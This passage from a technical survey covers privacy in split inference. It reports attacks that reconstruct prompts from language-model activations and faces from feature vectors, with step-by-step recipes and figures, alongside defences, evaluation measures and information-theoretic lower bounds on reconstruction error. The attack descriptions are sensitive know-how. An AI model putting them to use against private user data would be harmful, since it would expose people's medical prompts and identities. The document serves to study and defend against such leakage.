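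The tests assumed a device that runs the first five blocks and a server that has access to all the weights. AlpacaEval contains 805 general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq contains 7,321 patient-doctor dialogues averaging 112 tokens. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the attack recovers. ROUGE-L measures how much of the text is recovered in the right order, and 1 is a perfect score.

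| Model | AlpacaEval: precision / recall / ROUGE-L | iCliniq: precision / recall / ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% / 98.5% / 0.96 | 99.8% / 98.5% / 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% / 99.3% / 0.98 | 99.8% / 99.3% / 0.98 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% / 99.5% / 0.99 | 99.9% / 99.5% / 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.7% / 92.3% / 0.90 | 96.8% / 92.1% / 0.91 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.3% / 99.1% / 0.99 | 99.2% / 99.1% / 0.99 |

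On Qwen3-8B, ActInv and SipIt both recovered about 99.7% of tokens, but ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92. For this comparison, Fan and colleagues cut the prompts to a tenth of their length, or about four tokens each. They expect the difference in time to grow with longer prompts, because SipIt has to process the recovered text again for every new token.

ActInv is less accurate at deeper layers, as attacks on image classifiers were. When half of the feature values were deleted as a defence, its precision on AlpacaEval was 99.8% after two blocks of Qwen3-0.6B and 77.7% after seven. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes a search designed for deep layers. The search is restricted to combinations of a limited set of base vectors of the embedding space, which leaves it fewer places to get stuck. It recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of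 Llama-3-8B with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 86.9 out of 100.

### A learned decoder that checks its guesses

An attacker can also combine a trained decoder with the check that text allows. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, present a framework for testing many attacks on the same captured features. Their strongest reconstruction attack works as follows:

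1. Pass 32 short public documents through a copy of the device's layers and fit a linear map from each token's features back to its embedding.
2. Apply the map to the captured features and list, for each position, the 32 tokens whose embeddings fit best.
3. Build the text from left to right with a beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once. Extend each of the two best partial texts with every listed token, run the results through the device's layers, and keep the two whose features lie closest to the captured ones.

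The attack was tested on GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, using 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each and ten fine-tuned versions of the model. The attacker held either the published weights of the device's layers or the fine-tuned ones. The server sends back gradients during joint training but not during ordinary use of the model. An attacker who sees the gradients can use them to suggest half of the candidate tokens.

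| Split after layer | Weights held | Tokens, features only | Whole passages, features only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Published | 97.4% | 43.1% | 98.3% | 55.5% |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 51.4% | 98.7% | 66.1% |
| 6 | Published | 94.2% | 13.7% | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 20.2% | 98.3% | 58.6% |

The features-only attack cannot recover a token that is missing from its list of 32, even with the exact weights. In the same experiment, SipIt, which has no such list, recovered 95.3% of tokens after layer 6 with the published weights and 98.1% with the fine-tuned ones, with a limit of 128 steps per token.

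The search adds a great deal to the linear map, which alone recovered 63.3% of tokens after layer 6 on a separate sample of Wikipedia text. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, also decoded each position separately, using a small network trained on about 880 examples from Mistral-7B. It recovered 59% of tokens after two layers and 35% after eight, though results varied by up to ten percentage points between runs. Cunningham recommends running more layers on the device as the most effective defence measured, but describes the recovery figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Cunningham assumes that the server lacks the weights of the device's layers, which is true only if a developer retrains those layers and keeps them secret.

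### Counting what leaked

The share of tokens an attacker recovers can be a poor measure of privacy loss. If each word counts as one token, the prompt "Please tell the clinic that Okafor will come on Monday morning to collect the results of her latest HIV test" has 20 tokens. An attacker who recovers every word except "Okafor" has 95% of the tokens but not the patient's name. An attacker who recovers only "Okafor", "HIV" and "test" has 15% of the tokens but can infer that Okafor had an HIV test.

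Precision and recall can also hide errors in word order. ActInv returns as many tokens as the prompt has, so if Fan and colleagues had counted matches position by position, precision and recall would be equal. They differ, so the scores probably compare which tokens occur in the two texts. By such a count, "Ben sued Anna" is a perfect reconstruction of "Anna sued Ben". ROUGE-L detects the error because it uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), as Chae and Son did for transcripts. For an original $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the same length $n$,

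$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{n},$$

which is only 1/3 here.

Whole-document recovery counts a text only if every token is right, so small changes in accuracy per token have large effects. If errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy per token would leave $0.942^{32}$, or about 15%, of 32-token passages error-free, close to the measured 13.7%. The measure can also be too strict. In a companion paper, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), the features-only attack got the first token wrong in 47% of reconstructions after layer 6, but in a third of those cases the only error was a space before the word, which a reader would not notice.

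For text, the baseline guess is the most common token repeated at every position. Politis and Pappas found that this guess is right for 2.6% of tokens in Wikipedia text and 20.3% in source code. The linear map recovered 63.3% of tokens in Wikipedia text and 64.9% in code, so it improved on the baseline much more for Wikipedia. The map also recovered every token of a set of clinical notes, but Politis and Pappas had generated those notes from templates, so the result may not apply to real records.

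### Defences and their cost in quality

Fan and colleagues tested three ways to alter the features before the device sends them. One adds Gaussian noise, and another sets the smallest values to zero. The third, their own defence PriPert, also sets values to zero but chooses them by estimating how a change in the features carries back to the input embeddings. To measure the effect on answer quality, they had GPT-4o rate the model's answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The table shows ActInv's precision and the average rating for Qwen3-0.6B on AlpacaEval.

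| Defence | Strength | Precision of the attack | Answer quality (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Smallest values deleted | 50% | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| Smallest values deleted | 90% | 27.8% | 1.62 |
| PriPert | 50% deleted | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| PriPert | 90% deleted | 3.5% | 2.34 |

Noise stopped the attack only when it was strong enough to make the answers useless. PriPert has the best trade-off in the table, but its average rating combines very different scores. With half of the values deleted, the answers scored 3.82 for style and only 1.48 for completeness. PriPert also takes the device 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a fast graphics card, compared with 1.0 second for deleting the smallest values.

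The attack in this test was poorly adapted to deletion. ActInv does not allow for deleted features, although Fan and colleagues argue that it does because cosine distance ignores zeros. Suppose the right token has the features $(3, 4)$ and the device deletes the 3 and sends $(0, 4)$. The right token's cosine similarity to the message is 0.8, while a wrong token with the features $(1, 5)$ scores 0.98. An attacker who compared just the surviving values would find that only the right token matches exactly. Lei and colleagues improved their attack on deleted image features in the same way.

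PriPert sets some features to zero and sends the rest unchanged. In a model with 4,096 features per token, zeroing 90% leaves about 410 exact values, which should be more than enough to identify each token with a search like SipIt's. Fan and colleagues tested PriPert against three other attacks but not against SipIt. They also prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error, which they describe as independent of the attacker's strategy, but the proof assumes the attacker looks for an input that reproduces the altered features, including the zeros.

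Secret mixup is a defence for text used in joint training. The device mixes each feature vector with a real one from an earlier batch, in a ratio of three to one, and keeps secret which one it used. Against this defence, Politis and Pappas's attacks rebuilt at most 1.5% of passages exactly but still recovered 83–91% of tokens. Across the attacks, recovery of names fell from 67–97% to 48–66%, while recovery of numbers stayed at 94–97%. The defence raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, by 27–32%. The attacks were not adapted to the mixing, so Politis and Pappas treat the results as a lower bound on what an informed attacker would recover.

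They also tested compression. With a fixed random projection from 768 features to 64, an attacker who ignored the projection recovered less than 1% of tokens, below the baseline guess, but the projection also largely prevented the model from learning. Other compressors kept between 64 and 256 numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation in the features as possible. An attacker who knew one of these compressors and searched for embeddings that would produce the compressed message recovered 67% of tokens after layer 2, 51% after layer 6 and 19% after layer 11.

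## Reconstruction measures compared with what people recognise

Token accuracy and pixel error can misjudge how much private information a reconstruction reveals. An attacker who recovers 95% of the tokens in a medical prompt may still miss the patient's name. People recognise a face or read a sign without comparing pixel values, so a face may be recognisable in a reconstruction that differs from the original at almost every pixel. It may also be unrecognisable in one whose pixel values are close to the original.

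### A negative and an average face

In the earlier example of passport portraits, each pixel varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.1. Pixel values differ much more within a single portrait, since hair may be dark and the background bright. We assume that the values within a portrait have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

Suppose a decoder returns the photographic negative, $\hat{x} = 1 - x$. Its error at each pixel is $1 - 2x_i$, so

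$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-2x_i)^2 = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-0.5)^2 = 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25,$$

or 6 dB. A plain grey card would have a quarter of that error. SSIM is also close to its minimum. For a window with these statistics it is −0.99, because every bright spot in the original is dark in the copy. Yet the negative hides nothing. Subtracting each value from 1 restores the portrait exactly, and even before that step a viewer can see the glasses, the hairstyle and any lettering on the shirt.

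A decoder that always returns the average portrait, a blurred face, has an MSE of 0.01, one twenty-fifth of the negative's. The picture is the same for everyone, so it identifies nobody.

Reporting the baseline error beside the attack's would show that the average face is only the baseline guess. The negative would still look like a complete failure, because its error is 25 times the baseline. A sharp, correct portrait that comes out 0.15 too bright everywhere also has a high MSE of 0.0225, more than twice that of the average face, though the person's friends would recognise it at once.

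### Asking people what they can recognise

Sun and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur in practice. Their images came from gradient inversion attacks, which start from training gradients rather than features.

The study used five image datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette (everyday objects), CelebA (faces) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). For each dataset, the researchers attacked 14 classifiers, made by training two architectures in seven ways. One way was plain training, four used different kinds of altered training images, and two added a defence, either noise or pruning. The main attack was InvGrad, with DLG, CAFE and GradAttack as a further check.

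For the everyday objects, annotators labelled each reconstruction by choosing from a short list, which had 20 entries for CIFAR-100. They could also answer "none" if they could not make out the picture or the right class was missing. If the answer matched the one for the original, the picture counted as leaked. Few people can name a stranger or a rare breed, so for faces and dogs the annotators saw the original and the reconstruction together and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Some pairs were mismatched to counter a tendency to answer yes. Five people judged every picture, and the majority decided. For each classifier, they judged 600 reconstructions from CIFAR-100, 700 from Caltech-101 and 100 from each of the other sets.

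The share of recognisable pictures gives a ranking of the 14 classifiers from most to least leaky. Each automatic measure gives another ranking. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{(\text{pairs in the same order}) - (\text{pairs in the opposite order})}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, tau between SSIM's ranking of 14 classifiers and the human ranking was 0.29, which means that SSIM put roughly 65% of the 91 pairs of classifiers in the same order as people did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. LPIPS reached 0.40, and FID, the best of the usual measures, reached 0.56, or 78% of pairs.

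FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares whole sets of pictures. A program passes all the originals through an image classifier and computes the mean $m$ and the covariance $C$ of the resulting features. It does the same for the reconstructions, giving $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{C}$, and then calculates

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - \bar{m}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + \bar{C} - 2(C\bar{C})^{1/2}\big).$$

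FID is 0 when the originals and the reconstructions have the same feature mean and covariance. It doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder that reproduced every photo exactly but assigned each one to the wrong person would still get the best possible score, 0. Researchers use FID mainly to judge whether generated images look realistic as a group.

The table gives the absolute value of tau between each measure and people's judgement, because for some measures a lower score means a closer match. Sun and colleagues themselves trained SemSim, the measure in the last column.

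| Images | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

FID leads only on CIFAR-100, and on faces it is nearly useless. The order of the other measures also changes from row to row. With only 14 classifiers, the tau between two unrelated rankings is typically about 0.2 above or below 0 by chance, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.40 means little. The human rankings are also noisy, especially those based on 100 pictures per classifier.

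PSNR and MSE have different taus even though PSNR is calculated from MSE, probably because averaging PSNRs can rank two classifiers differently from averaging MSEs.

The measures also disagree most when a defence is being tested. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, found a correlation between SSIM and PSNR of 0.429 across all attacks, but 0.993 after excluding poor reconstructions. *SoK* therefore suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal when an attack partly fails, but little when it works well.

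### A classifier as the judge

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing people with classifiers. They counted how many reconstructions were labelled correctly by each of two networks trained on CIFAR-100, with test accuracies of 82% and 65%. Tau with the human ranking was 0.50 for the less accurate network and 0.70 for the more accurate one, which clearly outperformed the usual measures. However, this method needs an accurate classifier for exactly the categories in the pictures.

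Measuring an attack's success with a classifier also requires one that the attack cannot fool by accident. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that search for a picture that a face classifier will assign to a chosen person from its training data. Researchers usually measure success with a second classifier trained on the same photos. In one test, the second classifier accepted 91% of the pictures, while a vision-language model that compared them with real photos of the person accepted 28%. In a separate check, the vision-language model accepted 94% of true pairs and 4% of false ones, so the second classifier's errors probably explain the gap.

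### What carries over to features

All these measures compare two pictures regardless of how the attacker made them, so the negative and the average face cause the same trouble whether the attacker starts from gradients or from features. The values of tau may not carry over to features, because a one-pass feature decoder produces blur, a generative one invents sharp detail, and the annotators saw neither kind of picture. FIA-Flow's refinement stage made far more pictures recognisable while hardly changing the pixel error, which suggests that the mismatch between the measures and recognition is at least as large for features.

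What the annotators are asked also matters. If the server's job is to label a photo "bicycle", a reconstruction in which people recognise a bicycle gives it no new information. In this setting, asking about faces comes closer to measuring a real loss of privacy than asking about objects.

### SemSim, a measure trained on the answers

SemSim (semantic similarity) is a network $f$ that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The score of a reconstruction is the distance between its list and the original's, and a small distance means a leak. Sun and colleagues trained the network on triplets: an original $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people had recognised, and a reconstruction $x^-$ that they had not. The loss for one triplet is

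$$L = \max\{\, d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + \alpha,\; 0 \,\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the lists and $\alpha$ is a margin, set to 1. Suppose the recognisable picture lies at a distance of 0.5 and the unrecognisable one at 0.8. The loss is then 0.7, and training moves the recognisable picture closer and the other away. Once the unrecognisable picture is farther away by at least 1, the loss is 0 and the triplet has no further effect.

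SemSim was trained on four of the image sets and tested for agreement with people on the fifth, with each set held out in turn. It came first on every set, with a tau 0.13 to 0.27 higher than PSNR's. On CIFAR-100, this means it put 78 of the 91 pairs in the right order, compared with 67 for PSNR. A version trained only on InvGrad reconstructions had a tau of 0.73 to 0.75 on the three other attacks. Training on 50 originals, each with 14 labelled reconstructions, was enough for SemSim to beat PSNR and FID on CIFAR-100.

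SemSim still depends on people labelling pictures, and Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on pictures unlike those in its training. It may therefore not work on the output of a generative decoder without new labels. The labels also record recognition only as yes or no, although a picture can reveal a person's age and clothing without revealing the face. SemSim's score is a distance with no natural threshold, so it can be used to rank encoders by leakage but not to measure what share of photos leaked.

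Researchers still tend to use the older measures. *FedPix* (2026), which describes a way for devices to learn together by sharing compressed data, cites this study as precedent and reports leakage as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

### Putting names to reconstructed faces

Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, tested features directly. A face recognition system uses a network to turn each face into a feature vector, then stores the vectors and compares new faces with them. Some face recognition companies say a stolen database of vectors would reveal nothing sensitive because it holds only numbers.

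An attacker who steals a vector usually does not know whose it is, so similarity to the original photo is the wrong test. Wenger and colleagues instead followed the steps a real attacker would take. The attacker reconstructs a face, submits it to another face recognition system, and picks one person by eye from the short list of candidates it returns. The attack succeeds only if the right person is on the list and the attacker picks them.

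One study compared three trained decoders (NBNet, Vec2Face and one called Naive) with Eigenfaces, a search that repeatedly adds soft blobs of brightness to an image to bring its vector closer to the stolen one. On two recognisers trained for the study, Eigenfaces put the right person on the list at least 80% of the time with up to 5,000 people enrolled. The next best method, Vec2Face, reached 40%, and only with fewer than 50 people enrolled.

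Commercial systems identified people much less often. With 5,000 people enrolled and five candidates returned, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition listed the right person for fewer than 5% of the Eigenfaces pictures and at most 1% of the others. Five names picked at random would include the right one 0.1% of the time, so 1% is ten times chance. The two home-made recognisers had the same training photos and objective, which may explain why they were so much easier to match.

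Finally, Wenger and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each saw 20 reconstructions, five from each method, together with the five candidates from the home-made recognisers, and marked which candidates, if any, showed the same person. People were right for 50% of the Eigenfaces pictures on average, two and a half times the 20% that the paper gives for random guessing. The often-repeated claim that people were right four times as often as chance uses the upper quartile, 85%. The 20% baseline assumes one guess and one right answer among the five, but participants could mark several candidates, and someone who marks two at random succeeds 40% of the time.

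If the two steps are independent, an attacker using the home-made recognisers would name about 40% of the people ($0.8 \times 0.5$), and an attacker using the commercial systems would name fewer than 2.5%. For someone whose face is in the database, these rates are more useful than any reconstruction error.

Participants were right most often with Eigenfaces, but they expressed some confidence in only 85% of their answers for it, compared with 94% for Vec2Face and 92% for NBNet. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people were more confident about the other pictures because they looked cleaner.

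### Newer studies with human judges

Decoders have improved since then. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, reconstruct the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately and combine them into one face. They showed people a reconstruction and four real photos, one of them the original. Across 156 valid questionnaires, people picked the original 91.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The task was easier than Wenger's in 2022, because the three wrong photos were picked at random from a face collection and could differ in sex, age or hair colour. Wenger's participants had to choose among people whom a recogniser had found similar.

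The right answer was also the photo the features came from, and lighting, pose and expression can help to match it. On AgeDB, a set with photos of people at very different ages, a face recogniser matched 99.1% of the reconstructions by Shen and colleagues to their source photo, but only 33.0% to other photos of the same person, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers. For this reason, *DiffMI* (2025) uses other photos of the person as its main test.

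Studies that ask people whether two pictures show the same person need a control too. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports that people saw the right identity in 53–61% of reconstructions of such models' training data. To know how much of this is leakage, a reader would need to know how often people also say yes to pictures of two similar-looking strangers.

People and face recognition systems can also give different results for the same face. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods that alter a face photo to hide who it shows. These photos are altered rather than reconstructed, but the disagreement bears on any test of identity. The study used three face recognisers together to test whether each altered photo still matched the original, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers as matches. Then 22 people judged pairs of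 photos.

| Method | Recognisers no longer matched the photo | People still saw the same person |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| TIP-IM | 93.0% | 90.9% |
| CIAGAN | 95.9% | 11.4% |
| DiffAM | 0.4% | 63.6% |

TI-DIM and TIP-IM add patterns designed to fool recognisers, but people can still recognise the faces. DiffAM redraws the face, and recognisers identified its results better than people did. A test using only recognisers would have made TI-DIM and TIP-IM look safe, while DiffAM would have looked safer than it is if only people had judged it. Wei and colleagues had few raters and did not choose them to represent the population, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. They also found no rank correlation between LPIPS and how natural the raters thought the pictures looked.

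### Choosing a measure for each harm

A very small MSE means that everything has leaked. Otherwise, the measure has to follow from what the user stands to lose.

| Harm | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognises the scene | Share of reconstructions in which people, or a classifier the attack did not use, name the scene correctly | Always naming the most common scene |
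| Someone identifies a person | Share that a separate face recogniser links to other photos of that person, and share that people pick out among similar faces | A random pick from the same candidates |
| Someone reads a text | Share of words or codes that text-recognition software recovers | The best guess without the features |
| Someone learns one attribute | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the features themselves | Always guessing the most common value |

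For scenes, the test should leave out whatever the service is meant to learn. If an app identifies products, judges should say whether the room behind the product is a bedroom or an office. SemSim suits this harm better than the other measures do, if it is trained on labels for the question the judges answer.

An identity test should judge reconstructions with a recogniser other than the encoder under attack, as *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does. The result also depends on which reconstructions are counted. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) tests identity separately from PSNR and SSIM, but only on reconstructions in which a detector finds a face. The figures that Ren and colleagues give for the FracFace defence show the effect of such a filter. Among valid faces, the one-pass decoder scored 96.0% and the generative decoder 59.5%, but the one-pass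 decoder produced a valid face for only 60.2% of the photos, against 89.2% for the generative one. Over all photos, the two exposed 58% and 53% of people, so they posed a similar privacy risk. For recordings, searching a catalogue for the source clip serves the same purpose as this identity test.

An average over all pixels fails for text, as it did for the number plate. In pictures of digits on black, matching background pixels can similarly hide a failed reconstruction, so *LightSplit* (2026) also scores the foreground alone. Testers could crop a number plate or a letter in the same way, but software that reads the characters would test more directly whether the text is legible.

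An attacker can infer a person's attributes without reconstructing the input, as in the case of the sound sensor that removed the words but kept the voice. Each attribute needs its own score, because a protection method can hide the face and leave skin colour or body shape visible. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) therefore reports how much each method lowers a classifier's precision on each attribute.

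## Lower bounds on any attacker's reconstruction error

Face recognisers, text readers and human judges can be used to test what one attacker's reconstruction reveals, but a theorem is needed to bound what any attacker could achieve. The first important theorem ruled out the strongest privacy guarantee an encoder could have.

### Why useful features cannot be indistinguishable

Cryptographers require that someone who sees an encrypted message and knows it is one of two texts can do no better than chance at telling which one it is. The equivalent standard for features is that nobody can do better than chance at telling which of two inputs produced them. Carlini and colleagues proved, in the 2020 paper that broke InstaHide, that no useful encoding of data meets this standard. An encoder that always outputs the same value meets it, but its output is useless for learning.

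One of their theorems is about a whole training set that its owner encodes and publishes. Suppose a model trained on the encoded set reaches at least 51% accuracy on ordinary examples, and the labels could follow more than one rule. Then there are two datasets, differing in only one example, whose encodings an attacker can tell apart with probability 1/2 plus an amount of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The two differing examples are correctly labelled and have the same label, so the labels don't reveal which dataset was encoded. For 50,000 images the advantage may be tiny, but it is still too large for cryptography. Much larger advantages are acceptable in differential privacy.

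A second theorem is closer to split inference, because it assumes a model can predict labels from the encoded inputs. If a server can learn to answer any of many unrelated yes-or-no questions from the features, an attacker can tell the features of two random inputs apart with a probability that approaches 0.99 as the server's answers become more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a server can learn to answer ten unrelated questions from the features, each correctly 90% of the time. Two random photos differ on about five of the ten answers. An attacker who has both photos and the features of one can answer the questions from those features and pick the photo whose answers match better. If the photos differ on five answers, the attacker picks correctly 99% of the time.

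This argument does not apply to an encoder built to answer a single question, because it could send only the answer, and two cat photos would then look the same to the server. Most encoders keep far more information, so developers need a weaker guarantee, and the natural one is that nobody can reconstruct the input accurately. Carlini and colleagues call protection against reconstruction arguably the weakest form of privacy anyone could expect.

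### Fisher information

Suppose the input is one number $x$, and the device sends $z = ax$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who estimates $x$ as $z/a$ has an average squared error of $\sigma^2/a^2$. Its reciprocal, $a^2/\sigma^2$, is the Fisher information, which grows when the encoder responds more strongly to the input or the device adds less noise.

A real encoder has many inputs and outputs, and its response differs from one input to the next. Its Jacobian $J$ is the table of these responses, with one entry for how much each feature changes when each input value changes slightly. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, the logarithm of the probability of receiving $z$ is, apart from a constant,

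$$\log p(z \mid x) = -\frac{\lVert z - E(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Its gradient with respect to the input is $J^\top (z - E(x))/\sigma^2$. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Since $z - E(x)$ is just the noise, whose covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, the result is

$$F(x) = \frac{J^\top (\sigma^2 I)\, J}{\sigma^4} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, J^\top J.$$

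The calculation needs a smooth encoder as well as noise, so Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, and max pooling with average pooling. They summarise the Fisher information matrix by its diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL), the sum of its diagonal entries (its trace) divided by the number of input values $n$.

The Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, turns this number into a limit on the attacker:

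$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n}{\mathrm{Tr}\,F(x)} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}}.$$

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, first applied this bound to split inference. They ran a search attack on a network split after its first layer, using images of handwritten digits. The attack's error never fell below 1/dFIL, even when the layer had 10,000 outputs for an image of 784 pixels.

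The Cramér-Rao bound applies only to unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions equal the original on average over the noise. Realistic attackers are biased, because a smoothness penalty pulls reconstructions towards smooth pictures and a trained decoder pulls them towards typical ones. Even the baseline attacker, who ignores the features and always guesses the mean, is biased and can have an error below the bound. If $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the Fisher information is 0.01, the bound on the mean squared error is 100, but always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of 1.

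### Adding what the attacker already knows

In 2023 Maeng and colleagues replaced the Cramér-Rao bound with one based on the van Trees inequality, which covers biased attackers as well. It adds a term for the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbb{E}[F(x)] + \mathrm{Tr}\,S}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(x)^\top\big].$$

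Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability density of inputs, so $S$ measures how sharply that density changes between similar inputs. Tightly clustered inputs have a large $S$, and an attacker can guess them well without seeing any features.

For a single Gaussian input with variance $\tau^2$, $S$ is $1/\tau^2$ and the bound is

$$\frac{1}{a^2/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2},$$

which is exactly the error of the best possible attacker. When the features carry no information, it equals $\tau^2$, the error of the baseline guess.

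The average on the left is now over inputs as well as noise. No positive lower bound could hold for each input separately, because an attacker who always returns the same photo has zero error when that photo is the input.

The theorem also requires the inputs to have a smooth density. Suppose $x$ is either −1 or 1, with equal odds, and the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Treating $x$ as a Gaussian with variance 1 gives a minimum error of $1/(100+1)$, or about 0.01. But an attacker who rounds the received value to −1 or 1 is almost never wrong, so the true minimum is almost zero. Text has the same problem, because a token's embedding can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Natural images nearly have it too, since they occupy a very thin part of the space of possible pixel values.

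Maeng and colleagues handled this by adding Gaussian noise to the images themselves, a step called smoothing. They then trained a network to estimate the gradient of the log density and calculated $S$ from its output. The theorem holds for every attacker when $S$ is correct, but for photos $S$ is an estimate.

### One value recovered, one hidden

The 2023 bound adds up the information about all the input values before it takes the reciprocal. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, do this in the opposite order:

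$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[F(x)] + S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

Take an input of two independent Gaussian values, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The encoder sends the first value with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and ignores the second. The Fisher information is 100 for the first value and 0 for the second, and the prior adds 1 to each, giving 101 and 1. The 2023 bound is

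$$\frac{2}{101 + 1} = \frac{2}{102} \approx 0.02.$$

The 2026 bound is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{101} + \frac{1}{1}\right) \approx 0.505.$$

The second figure is the exact error of the best attacker. This attacker recovers the first value with an error of about 0.01 but can only guess the second value, with an error of 1. The 2023 figure is a valid lower bound, but it is 25 times too low. The two bounds are equal only when the combined information is the same in every direction. Otherwise, the 2026 bound is higher.

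The better bound is also easier to misread. The baseline error is 1, so a minimum error of 0.505 means that at least half of the uncertainty remains on average across the two values, but the attacker has still recovered the first value almost perfectly. If that value is a patient's blood alcohol level and the second is the temperature of the room, the attacker has learned the only sensitive one.

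A developer can avoid this mistake by checking the lower bound for each value separately. These bounds are the diagonal entries of the inverse matrix, here 0.01 and 1. For an image, the developer could average only the entries for the pixels of a face or a number plate.

### Encoders that add no noise

Most encoders that developers use add no noise, and for them the 2023 bound is zero. The 2026 bound would also be zero if the encoder responded to every direction in the input. But some encoders ignore certain directions completely, so that moving the input along them leaves the features unchanged. The reconstruction then cannot follow the movement either. Hwang and colleagues collect these directions in a matrix $U$ and prove that

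$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(U^\top S\, U\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

If the encoder in the example sends the first value without noise, $U$ contains only the direction of the second value and the bound is 0.5. The bound is again exact, because the attacker knows the first value and has to guess the second.

The bound counts a direction only if moving the input along it never changes the features, whatever the input. Suppose the encoder sends the square of a single zero-mean Gaussian value, $z = x^2$. The sign is lost, so an attacker's best guess is 0, the same as the baseline guess. The bound is still zero, because small changes in $x$ change $z$ almost everywhere. Fisher information measures how the features respond to small changes in the input, so it doesn't capture that two distant inputs, $x$ and $-x$, have the same features.

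In practice, few directions have a measured response of exactly zero, partly because Hwang and colleagues estimate the encoder's responses from a sample of 256 images. They therefore also treat a direction as ignored if the encoder's squared response to it is less than 0.0001 times the largest squared response. With this threshold, no attack in their tests had an error below the bound, but some did with a threshold of 0.01. With no threshold, the bound was always valid but very loose.

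With the threshold, the calculated bound is a rule of thumb and no longer a guarantee. Suppose an encoder sends the first value and 0.005 times the second, both without noise. The squared response to the second value is 0.000025, well under the threshold, so the calculated bound is 0.5. But an attacker who knows the encoder can multiply the second number by 200 and recover both values exactly.

### A bound on LPIPS

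Hwang and colleagues also bounded errors measured in the features of another network, as LPIPS does. Let $\Psi(x)$ be the list of features that LPIPS compares, $J_\Psi$ its Jacobian, and $P$ the operation that keeps only the part of a change that the encoder ignores. For an encoder without noise,

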